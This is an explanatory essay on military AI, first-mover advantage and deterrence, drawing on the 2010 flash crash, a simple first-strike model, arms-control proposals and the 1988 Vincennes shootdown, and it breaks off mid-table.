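# Military AI, first-mover advantage and the stability of deterrence

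## What is claimed about speed, first adoption and deterrence

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for armed forces that once required human sight or reasoning, such as finding a vehicle in hours of drone video, steering a drone after its radio link has failed, matching weapons to targets, and planning supplies. Armed forces have been automating parts of fighting for well over a century. Governments and scholars disagree about whether AI will give a lasting advantage to the states that adopt it fastest, and whether it will make wars easier to start.

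The current US administration is acting on the view that speed of adoption is decisive. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread robotic and autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command is still a plan, with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its planners were setting themselves near-term deadlines two months after the announcement.

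Hegseth had given his reasons in January, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told officials to treat the rate of adoption as a decisive variable, and he wanted troops to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

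By contrast, Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of technology, and Jon Lindsay, who studies information technology in war, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that AI makes human judgement more valuable in war and could make wars longer and less decisive.

### First to adopt and first to strike

People in this debate use "first-mover advantage" to mean two things. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, uses it to mean the advantage of adopting AI early, and argues that the first military to put cooperating AI programs to work as planners, logisticians and intelligence officers will have an edge that is "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Bondar and Mande (2026) make a similar claim about software that directs large numbers of drones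 and other weapons at once. They expect the first country to build it to have an advantage comparable to that of the first country with a nuclear bomb.

An essay in Small Wars Journal is about acting first once the shooting starts. Its author imagines a war between militaries run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Every nanosecond counts, the first decisive battles may be over before a president can decide anything, and the side that slows down to let people intervene loses its forces. (The author still wants a human being to take the decision to start such a war.)

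A first adopter is a state that fields a new military technology before its rivals. It is not necessarily the state that attacks first. Volunteers in Ukraine began building Delta, now the country's battlefield management software, in 2016. Russia invaded Ukraine, but according to Bondar and Mande it is still working on its equivalent.

The two meanings also go with different reasons for starting a war. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, though historians disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A race to adopt AI creates preventive motives. The state that is falling behind may prefer to fight before the gap widens, and the state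 in front may prefer to fight before it loses its lead, if it expects to lose it. Fast weapons create pre-emptive motives, because a government that fears losing most of its forces in the first hour of a war has reason to strike first.

### The argument and its rival

The alarming version of the argument runs both kinds of first move together. Taken apart, it has five links:

1. Machines replace military personnel.
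2. The forces that make this change gain a large edge in fighting.
3. The edge lasts, because rivals cannot soon copy it or counter it.
4. Combat becomes too fast for people to control.
5. That speed rewards whoever strikes first, and so weakens deterrence.

Any of these claims can be false while others are true, and few people hold all five. The US strategy relies on the first three and treats speed as something to exploit. It plainly does not treat this as a threat to deterrence, which one of its seven showcase projects, Project Grant, is supposed to strengthen. Scholars who worry about escalation care mainly about the last two claims, which don't require anyone to have a lead. Two evenly matched forces with equally fast machines could be as dangerous to each other as two unequal ones, perhaps more so. A lasting lead can even reduce the pressure to strike quickly to some extent, because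 a state that is far ahead has little to fear from an enemy's first strike and can wait, although its weaker rival may feel that it can't.

The rival argument starts by denying that machines will simply replace people. On that basis, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) forecasts uncertainty, organisational friction and chronic controversy rather than quick robotic wars. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that war at machine speed will ever arrive, writing that it is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, doubts that AI will provide better foresight, one of the main sources of the expected advantage, because the data that would reveal a coming surprise are often missing, corrupted or faked by the enemy. *From Substitution to Augmentation* (Internet Governance Project,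 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that machines cannot do strategy at all. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument does not depend on that claim, which is far more vulnerable to further progress in AI.

Even if sceptics such as Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that AI-enabled wars will be slow and indecisive, it doesn't follow that leaders will be more reluctant to start them. A government that wrongly expects a quick win can still launch a surprise attack.

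### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect that the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Because deterrence depends on what the rival believes, it can break down if the rival's leaders are confident in a weapon that wouldn't actually work. For the same reason, an effective weapon doesn't deter a rival that doesn't believe it works.

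Strategic stability is a narrower idea from the nuclear age. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a situation in which two sides that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. A government may still choose war, but only if it sees no other way to protect its core interests. Neither side starts a war it doesn't want out of fear of the other. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, notes that the idea applies beyond nuclear weapons, and the argument about fast AI depends on this.

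The size of that fear depends on the first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side expects to do if it attacks first than if the enemy does. When this advantage is small, a government can risk waiting to find out whether an alarming report is true. A country can have a large military edge and hardly any first-strike advantage if it is sure of winning no matter who attacks first.

### The decision cycle and human control

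Officers often describe fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised this "OODA loop", named after the steps' initials. In an air-defence battery, a radar picks up an object (observe). The crew work out whether it is a missile or an airliner (orient). The commander weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of being wrong (decide), and the battery fires or holds (act). The radar then picks up the result, and the cycle begins again. The loop is a useful simplification, as the steps in a real headquarters overlap and feed back into each other.

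Machines have entered the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop one step at a time. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, industrial weapons took over much of the acting, and digital sensors and networks then took over much of the observing. AI is now moving into orientation, the work of interpreting what the sensors have found. The two camps disagree mostly about the next step, deciding.

By completing its decision cycle faster than its enemy, a force can keep changing the situation before the enemy has responded to the last change. Soldiers call this getting inside the opponent's decision loop. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the ambition as operating at "machine speed", and Horowitz counts it among the reasons militaries want AI. In the argument about stability, the phrase means more exactly a pace of detecting, deciding and firing that is too fast for people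 to review each action. Fast weapons alone don't meet this definition, because shells have always flown faster than people can react.

How much that matters depends on where the people stand. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sets out the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rulebook on autonomy in weapons:

- With a person *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The directive's term is semi-autonomous.
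- With a person *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With a person *out of the loop*, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human action. This is what the directive means by a lethal autonomous weapon system.

CSIS analysts pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the Department of Defense directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, although many people believe US policy requires one. Under the directive, commanders may use supervised weapons against sudden or massed attacks on crewed ships and bases, so long as the weapons do not select people as targets. Most uses beyond this need approval from senior officials. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within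 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone that hits them, because they think the lethal decision is increasingly made in that software.

The formal category is only a rough guide to how much control anyone has. An operator who approves forty machine-made recommendations an hour is formally in the loop, but may be accepting them with little checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A supervisor who has three seconds to press a stop button may have similarly little control. Speed and loss of control are also separate properties, as Horowitz argued in an earlier talk, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. A drone that circles for hours and then picks its own target is slow but not under human control, while a ship's defensive gun can be extremely fast with a sailor supervising it.

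### What would count as evidence

To judge whether machines replace people, it is better to count the people the whole force needs for a given amount of fighting than the robots at the front. That count includes those who charge the batteries, watch the video and repair the software. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. If that number fell while the strikes stayed as effective, and no staff were added elsewhere to compensate, that would be strong evidence of replacement. If soldiers merely moved from the trench to the workshop, they would be safer, which matters a great deal, but the army would still need them. Most of this evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and it can be compared with the prediction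 from Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument.

Whether AI gives a large edge is harder to establish, because researchers can almost never compare two forces that differ only in whether they have it. In the 2026 war on Iran, only one side had fast targeting, but the United States was far ahead in aircraft, satellites and munitions even without AI, so a quick victory would not by itself have shown much about AI's effect. A war that dragged on despite fast targeting would be more informative, because it would suggest that the speed of finding and hitting targets was not what kept the attacker from winning.

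The evidence on how long a military lead lasts is mostly historical, and concerns how long rivals took to acquire the same technology or find a way to counter it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier to show that inventing a weapon does not guarantee an advantage. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval war. Even Bondar and Mande's nuclear comparison, in which the first country to build the bomb held the advantage for a generation, depends on how the advantage is measured. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, so any longer American lead has to be in numbers and means of delivery. Other evidence comes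 from earlier military inventions, from the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* onwards, and from the rate at which each side in Ukraine has copied the other. With advanced AI, a lead could also reinforce itself, which a lead in battleships could not do.

Testing the claim that combat has become too fast for people requires knowing how many seconds pass between detecting a threat and the last useful moment to fire, how long a person takes to make a meaningful check, and what operators did with the time they had. Crews of automatic air defences have worked under this time pressure for decades, and two disasters left a detailed record, the shooting down of an airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and the friendly-fire losses to Patriot batteries in 2003. In the stock-market crash of May 2010, unlike in those cases, automated systems on several sides reacted to one another, although a market differs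 from combat in that an exchange can halt trading. The claim would be weaker if other stages of an operation were still slow. If aircraft still have to fly to the target and politicians still have to approve the target list, a faster decision may just mean a longer wait at the next stage.

The last link, from speed to striking first, has the least direct evidence, because no two major powers with heavily automated forces have yet faced each other in a crisis. Horowitz says that, at least for nuclear forces, the evidence needed for an empirical verdict does not exist. The nearest substitutes are war games and simulated crises, where researchers can vary how fast or how automated the forces are and count how often the players, human or AI, escalate. Nuclear history includes false alarms and other cases in which real leaders and officers were under time pressure, though with older machines.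 The argument would gain support if people who believed the other side's machines were fast attacked sooner than people who didn't, all else being equal.

The claim would lose support if fear of retaliation kept governments waiting anyway, or if speed turned out to help the side under attack. Horowitz thinks governments confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, should be less tempted to take risks with AI. Faster detection of a missile launch could also give a leader more minutes to think. He expects the danger to change with experience. Militaries tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves, so a crisis that ends well in one period is weak evidence about the others.

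## The 2010 stock-market crash and the fear of war at machine speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with US shares already down for the day, the main indexes fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. Trading programs from many firms had been reacting to one another's orders. People who worry about automated weapons have since used the crash as an example of fast machines on several sides producing a result that none of their owners wanted.

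### How the crash unfolded

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of it concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors trade it electronically on an exchange that CME Group runs in Chicago, often to bet on the whole market or to protect against losses on shares they own.

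Worries about Greek government debt had pushed prices down all day. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than half their early-morning value, so any large sale would move the price more than usual.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts by a method that took account of price and time.

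Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, close to the most they normally hold. Over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000 of them. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in that time, a third of the market's volume, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary. Waddell & Reed's program tied its sales to volume, so it sold faster when volume jumped, even though the market had probably not absorbed its earlier orders. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Share prices fell too, because other firms' programs were buying the cheaper E-Minis and selling the matching shares to profit from the price difference.

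By 2:45 few traders wanted to buy E-Minis and keep them. In fourteen seconds the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, while their combined holding grew by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The big seller's rule took account only of trading volume, which was high largely because traders did not want to keep what they had bought.

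The fall in the E-Mini ended at 2:45:28. According to CME Group, the price had dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

For a quarter of an hour, individual shares fared worse than futures. Many firms had set their systems to stop after a sudden price move so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. As one system after another stopped, buyers disappeared. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments before, some at a penny or less. The firms' separate pauses helped to cause this disruption, whereas a single pause for all traders had calmed the futures market.

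People still argue about how much blame the big sale deserves. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed pointed out that its trades came to about 1% of the day's volume in the contract. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many more sellers were waiting. He pleaded guilty the next year. Two other features of the day matter more for the comparison with war than the division of blame. The main programs did roughly what their owners had told them to, as far as the regulators could tell, and at least one participant was feeding the others false signals, as any competent enemy would.

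### From trading programs to weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, popularized the military version of this story in his book *Army of None* (2018). He calls it a "flash war", meaning unintended escalation by automated forces that react to each other faster than people can intervene.

Scharre set out the reasoning with Horowitz in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Wars are full of small mistakes, such as shots at the wrong target and patrols that cross the wrong line. People usually have time to notice these and explain them away. If machines handle the exchange, a mistake could grow into something catastrophic before anyone steps in. Ending the war could become harder too, since a government can't recall a drone that has no radio link.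 (Human forces have the same problem to some extent. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly.)

Both men expect competition to push armed forces into giving up control, though neither thinks the forces want to. A trading firm that waited for human approval would similarly lose deals to firms that didn't. Robert Work posed the dilemma to his colleagues by asking about rivals who build "Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly.

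The CNAS paper also gives a reason besides speed why automated forces might handle an incident worse than human ones. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". No AI system could make sense of such an order in 2021. This part of the argument has weakened since, because the best language models can now discuss such instructions sensibly, but the software that steers a small drone and has to react in a fraction of a second is probably still much simpler. A rival also has more trouble telling whether anyone intended an action when a machine took it than when a human crew did.

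### Two swarms in contact

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, gives the most concrete version of the flash war argument. It describes a severe political crisis in which two countries each expect that war may break out, and their swarms of armed drones are operating close to each other. A swarm that waits to be hit may not survive, so its software has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, by dodging or shooting back. Then one side's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. That swarm fires, the other detects real shots and fires too, and the two countries are fighting. A sudden manoeuvre or an ordinary malfunction could have the same effect.

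Altmann and Sauer's central claim is that nobody could rule this out beforehand. Each country can test its own swarm, but not against the enemy's software, which is secret and may have changed recently.

Their other civilian example shows the mechanism more clearly than the crash does. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the two prices, worked out the rules. One seller charged about 0.998 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Neither rule was foolish by itself, but each round multiplied the price by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.27, so ten rounds multiplied it by more than ten.

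The book prices ran away because the combined factor was greater than one. If it had been below one, they would have settled. The prices changed only about once a day, so speed wasn't the cause; it only affects whether somebody notices in time. The same ought to hold for weapons. If each side's machines answer an attack with a little less force than they met, the exchange dies out, and if they answer with a little more, it grows. Many officers would call it sensible to hit back slightly harder, but two teams of programmers who each choose that policy can build a growing exchange without knowing it. A slow version would be an ordinary escalating border conflict, in which diplomats would have days to work.

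Altmann and Sauer say the danger doesn't arise against an enemy without autonomous weapons, because the machines then have nothing to react to in this way. But they expect rivals to catch up fairly soon, since autonomy is largely software, which is easy to copy and steal.

Altmann and Sauer also think drone swarms give governments a strong reason to launch a deliberate first attack. Drones keep a country's own soldiers out of danger, small ones can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm coming from many directions is hard to stop. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 tiny drones that could keep formation by themselves. A drone that size could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a leader or wreck an antenna. Whether these advantages together do encourage a first attack depends on how well defences cope, which Altmann and Sauer admit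 was still unclear in 2017.

So far, the evidence for flash war consists of analogies and a few incidents in which automatic air defences fired at the wrong aircraft.

### The fear of losing quickly

The speed of machines can be dangerous even if they never start a war by accident. Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines how this speed affects leaders. In remarks reported by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed may let a country win sooner but may also make it lose sooner. A government that expects a long war can lose the first battle and still mobilise, call on its allies or negotiate, but one that expects to lose within hours has to make all its important choices before the shooting starts.

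One such choice is to attack first, and another is to hand over the decision in advance. Horowitz's later article mentions pre-delegation, which gives commanders in the field standing authority to fire, and launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. A leader might also hand the decision to a machine. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, names both automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed as sources of unintended escalation. Officers with less time to decide depend more on the machine's assessment of events.

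Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders generally dislike limiting their own options. Nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war badly and quickly, so a faster defeat wouldn't be a new problem. And armies have strong reasons to want weapons they can control.

In a simple model, the pressure to strike first depends on what leaders expect. The model's numbers are invented and don't describe any real pair of countries. Winning a war is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the damage from war subtracts c whoever wins. Peace is worth v. A government believes it would win with probability f if it struck first and with probability s if the enemy did. It puts the probability that the enemy is about to attack at p.

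If the government strikes, it can expect f − c. If it waits, it gets s − c when the attack comes and v when it doesn't, which averages out at p(s − c) + (1 − p)v. Striking is the better choice when the first quantity is larger than the second, and rearranging gives

p > (v − f + c) / (v − s + c)

The right-hand side is a threshold. Once a government's fear of attack rises above it, the government does better by striking, even though it would have preferred peace. With v = 0.5, the formula gives the following values.

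| Situation | f | s | c | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first helps a little | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 71% |
| Striking first helps a lot | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Only the fear of being struck first grows | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 45% |
| Only the hope from striking first grows | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Striking first helps a lot, but war is ruinous | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 60% |
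| Being struck first is better | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.3 | never |

In the first two rows the sides are evenly matched, and the only difference is how much the first blow matters. Where it matters less, a government would have to think war more likely than not before it struck, but where it matters more, it would only have to think war 10% likely.

The two middle rows separate Horowitz's fear of losing quickly from the hope of winning quickly. With these numbers, the hope is more destabilizing. Fear alone lowers the threshold from 71% to 45%, and even a government certain to lose if struck first (s = 0) would have a threshold of 31%. Hope alone lowers it to 14%. A first strike still starts a war, with all its costs, so a government needs to be fairly confident of winning before striking looks better than waiting and risking an attack. So if AI makes leaders afraid without making them confident,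 the effect on stability is probably smaller than the phrase "losing at machine speed" suggests.

All of these quantities are beliefs, and they can be wrong. Suppose the first row is true, but advisers impressed by a new targeting system have persuaded a government that the second row is. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that the enemy is about to attack. It calculates that striking is worth 0.45 and waiting 0.39, so it strikes. But the new system hasn't changed the true values, which are 0.25 for striking and 0.43 for waiting.

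False alarms affect p, the estimated chance of attack. Suppose that the enemy really is preparing to attack on 100 of 10,000 tense days, and that a warning system goes off on 95% of those days and 5% of the others. It would give 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so a government that hears an alarm should put the chance of attack at 95 in 590, or about 16%. That is far below a threshold of 71% but well above one of 9%, so an alarm that officials could safely wait out in a slow war would be a reason to strike in a fast one. Better sensors would reduce the number of false alarms but make each alarm more convincing. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, there would be only 99 false alarms, but the chance of attack after an alarm would rise to 49%.

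The rival makes the same calculation. If each government knows that the other's threshold for attacking is low, each has to raise its estimate of how likely it is to be attacked. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The model leaves out most of what governments do in a crisis, such as moving aircraft out of reach, warning the other side or calling it. The low threshold is also sensitive to the invented numbers. If peace is worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises from 9% to 33%. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. In the fifth row, a ruinous enough war raises the threshold back to 60%, however much striking first helps. This fits Horowitz's view that confidence in retaliation makes AI less dangerous.

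### How far the comparison with markets holds

The clearest difference between the crash and a war is that CME Group could stop all E-Mini trading, because every order went through its computers. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that no comparable authority stands above states. After the close, the exchanges also cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

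Different incentives also make the military case harder. Trading firms needed no encouragement to switch their systems off on 6 May, because doing so protected them even though it hurt the market. A navy that orders its machines to hold fire during an exchange helps to calm the crisis but leaves its own ships exposed, so it probably needs a good deal of confidence that the other side is stopping too.

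Distance can make war slower than trading. An order to sell can travel between computers in milliseconds, but an anti-ship missile flying a little below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, takes more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometres. That's long enough for a commander to see that only one missile is coming, and for somebody to claim it was a mistake. A drone swarm flying at 50 metres a second would reach a rival swarm a kilometre away in 20 seconds, and cyberattacks and radio jamming take hardly any time. The danger of a flash war is therefore greatest in computer networks and where rival forces already operate close together, as they do in the South China Sea and along the border between India and Pakistan.

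A country that expects incoming missiles to destroy its launchers has to decide before they land whether to launch its own, however slowly they fly, while a country whose forces would mostly survive can wait out even a very fast weapon. Horowitz notes that hypersonic missiles, which are fast but need no AI, put leaders under similar time pressure. He thinks AI adds something particular, because the pressure rises just when people have a machine they can hand the decision to.

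How a local exchange of fire would spread is less clear than the analogy implies. The fall in the E-Mini reached the share market within minutes because programs were constantly trading one against the other. Two drone swarms can destroy each other without moving any warships elsewhere, unless software or standing orders link the swarms to the warships. In most forces today a person still has to approve bringing in other forces, so leaders would decide how to respond to a clash between machines. This is a good reason to worry more about the networks that would connect autonomous drones to other forces than about the drones themselves. Even a contained clash could lead to war if leaders read it as the start of an attack.

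It is also unclear whether speed favours the attacker. Automatic defensive guns exist because missiles arrive too fast for people to react, and the guns' speed raises the chance of surviving the first blow (s in the model). In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the related question of what happens when both sides put more into a fight. In their simple models of ground invasion and of attacks on software, early increases favour the attacker and later ones favour the defender. A handful of defenders can't cover a long border, so a few extra troops on each side help an invader who is looking for a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, more on both sides mostly help the defender. Likewise, a defender who searches a program thoroughly enough will have fixed nearly every flaw an attacker could find.

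Their models are about quantity, so applying them to speed means assuming that faster aiming software is rather like having more guns, since it lets each gun or interceptor drone deal with more attackers. If so, the swarms that alarmed Altmann and Sauer might favour attackers while swarms are new and scarce, and defenders once both sides have plenty. This assumption fails if the first strike can disable the defender's sensors, because guns without working sensors gain nothing from fast software. In the model, anything that lowers f and raises s raises the threshold. When being struck first is better than striking first, as in the last row of the table, no amount of fear makes a pre-emptive attack worthwhile.

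### What could take the place of a trading pause

War has no referee, so states have to agree on their own rules. Scharre and Horowitz propose an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their warships and set up regular consultations. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet. Governments would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces might share a hotline for incidents in progress.

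Anyone nearby can see whether a drone is following such an agreement. Most other arms control for software is hopeless because inspectors can't see a drone's code, and its owner could change the code minutes after they left. The CNAS paper suggests a rule that a country could adopt alone, by announcing that its autonomous craft never fire first but always fire back. If every country did this, no exchange of fire would start on purpose.

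The shoot-second rule has two weaknesses. First, it does not limit how hard the machines hit back. The booksellers' prices suggest that this matters a great deal, so a useful agreement would also have to limit the size of the response. Second, the rule relies on sensors to identify correctly who fired. In Altmann and Sauer's story, the swarm that mistook sunlight for a rocket would have been obeying the rule.

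The record of similar agreements is mixed. Scharre and Horowitz regard the 1972 agreement as a success. The United States and China signed deals on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents between them have continued. India and China fought in the Himalayas in 2020 despite their border agreements, though both sides largely kept a promise not to use firearms, which probably saved lives. In the First World War, submarine crews could follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships only by surfacing and risking their boats, and the rules collapsed. States seem to keep such rules when doing so puts them at little disadvantage. Limiting how fast its own machines may respond could put a state at a serious disadvantage in a war, but much less of one in peacetime patrols, where an agreement would have its best chance.

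The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is less demanding. According to Horowitz, sixty countries have endorsed it. Their commitments include testing their systems and keeping the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. This resembles a circuit breaker, except that each country controls only its own switch. The declaration has no legal force, and Russia and China have not endorsed it, so it doesn't cover the encounters that worry people most. It mainly helps officials in the endorsing governments, who can cite it when a project is moving too fast.

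The United Nations talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, cover more states. The convention has 128 parties and already bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop". A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

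Binding rules have wide support, and in October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the obstacle was the states with the most advanced weapons, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) therefore expected a text weak enough for every state to accept. "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had asked for full negotiations.

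Even a strong treaty from the Geneva talks might do little about flash war, because the talks are mostly about the laws of war and the protection of civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects are unpredictable. The ban on targeting people wouldn't cover two swarms that shoot only at each other, but the ban on unpredictable weapons might, if governments accepted Altmann and Sauer's point that a swarm predictable on its own becomes unpredictable when it meets an enemy's.

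In 2017, Altmann and Sauer considered a narrower deal in which the leading powers would keep their swarms apart and put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They doubted that any capable state would accept the loss of military power, and preferred a treaty banning the deployment and use of all autonomous weapons, whatever the target. To check compliance, they suggested putting a tamper-proof recorder in every weapon to log sensor data and the operator's orders. An international body could request the log after a suspicious incident. Investigators would get it long after a government had needed to decide whether the other side meant to attack, but a credible log could still keep an accident from becoming a grievance that leads to another crisis.

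## Automatic air defences: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

Weapons that can fire without a human order for each shot have been in service since about 1980, mostly to protect ships and bases from missiles. Official investigators have reconstructed some of the mistakes by their crews almost second by second, but there is no comparable record for drone swarms yet.

### What the operator decides

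Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. Its useful range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. Nobody can assess a radar picture in that time, so the crew have to decide earlier. They can put the gun in an automatic mode, in which it searches, tracks and fires by itself, and they can order "hold fire" to stop it shooting. Keeping the gun from firing automatically is also risky. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

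Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and longer-range missiles. The crew write rules in advance about which tracks count as threats, based on factors such as speed, height and direction. Scharre, who visited Aegis crews for *Army of None*, describes settings that range from manual control to a mode in which the ship fires at anything that fits the rules unless a person stops it.

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its software sorts each radar track into a category such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve the launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches unless an operator intervenes.

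Crews can sometimes intervene after a launch too. In American air defence, a cease-fire order stops new shots but lets missiles already in the air continue. A hold-fire order also requires crews to destroy those missiles, if the equipment allows it. Both orders depend on somebody realising in time that the target is the wrong one.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

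The Aegis computers on the *Vincennes* recorded the ship's sensor data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | What the computers recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending towards the ship |
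| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing, with one operator recalling 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its airway, just over three nautical miles from the centre | Not flying like an airliner, perhaps moving into position to attack |

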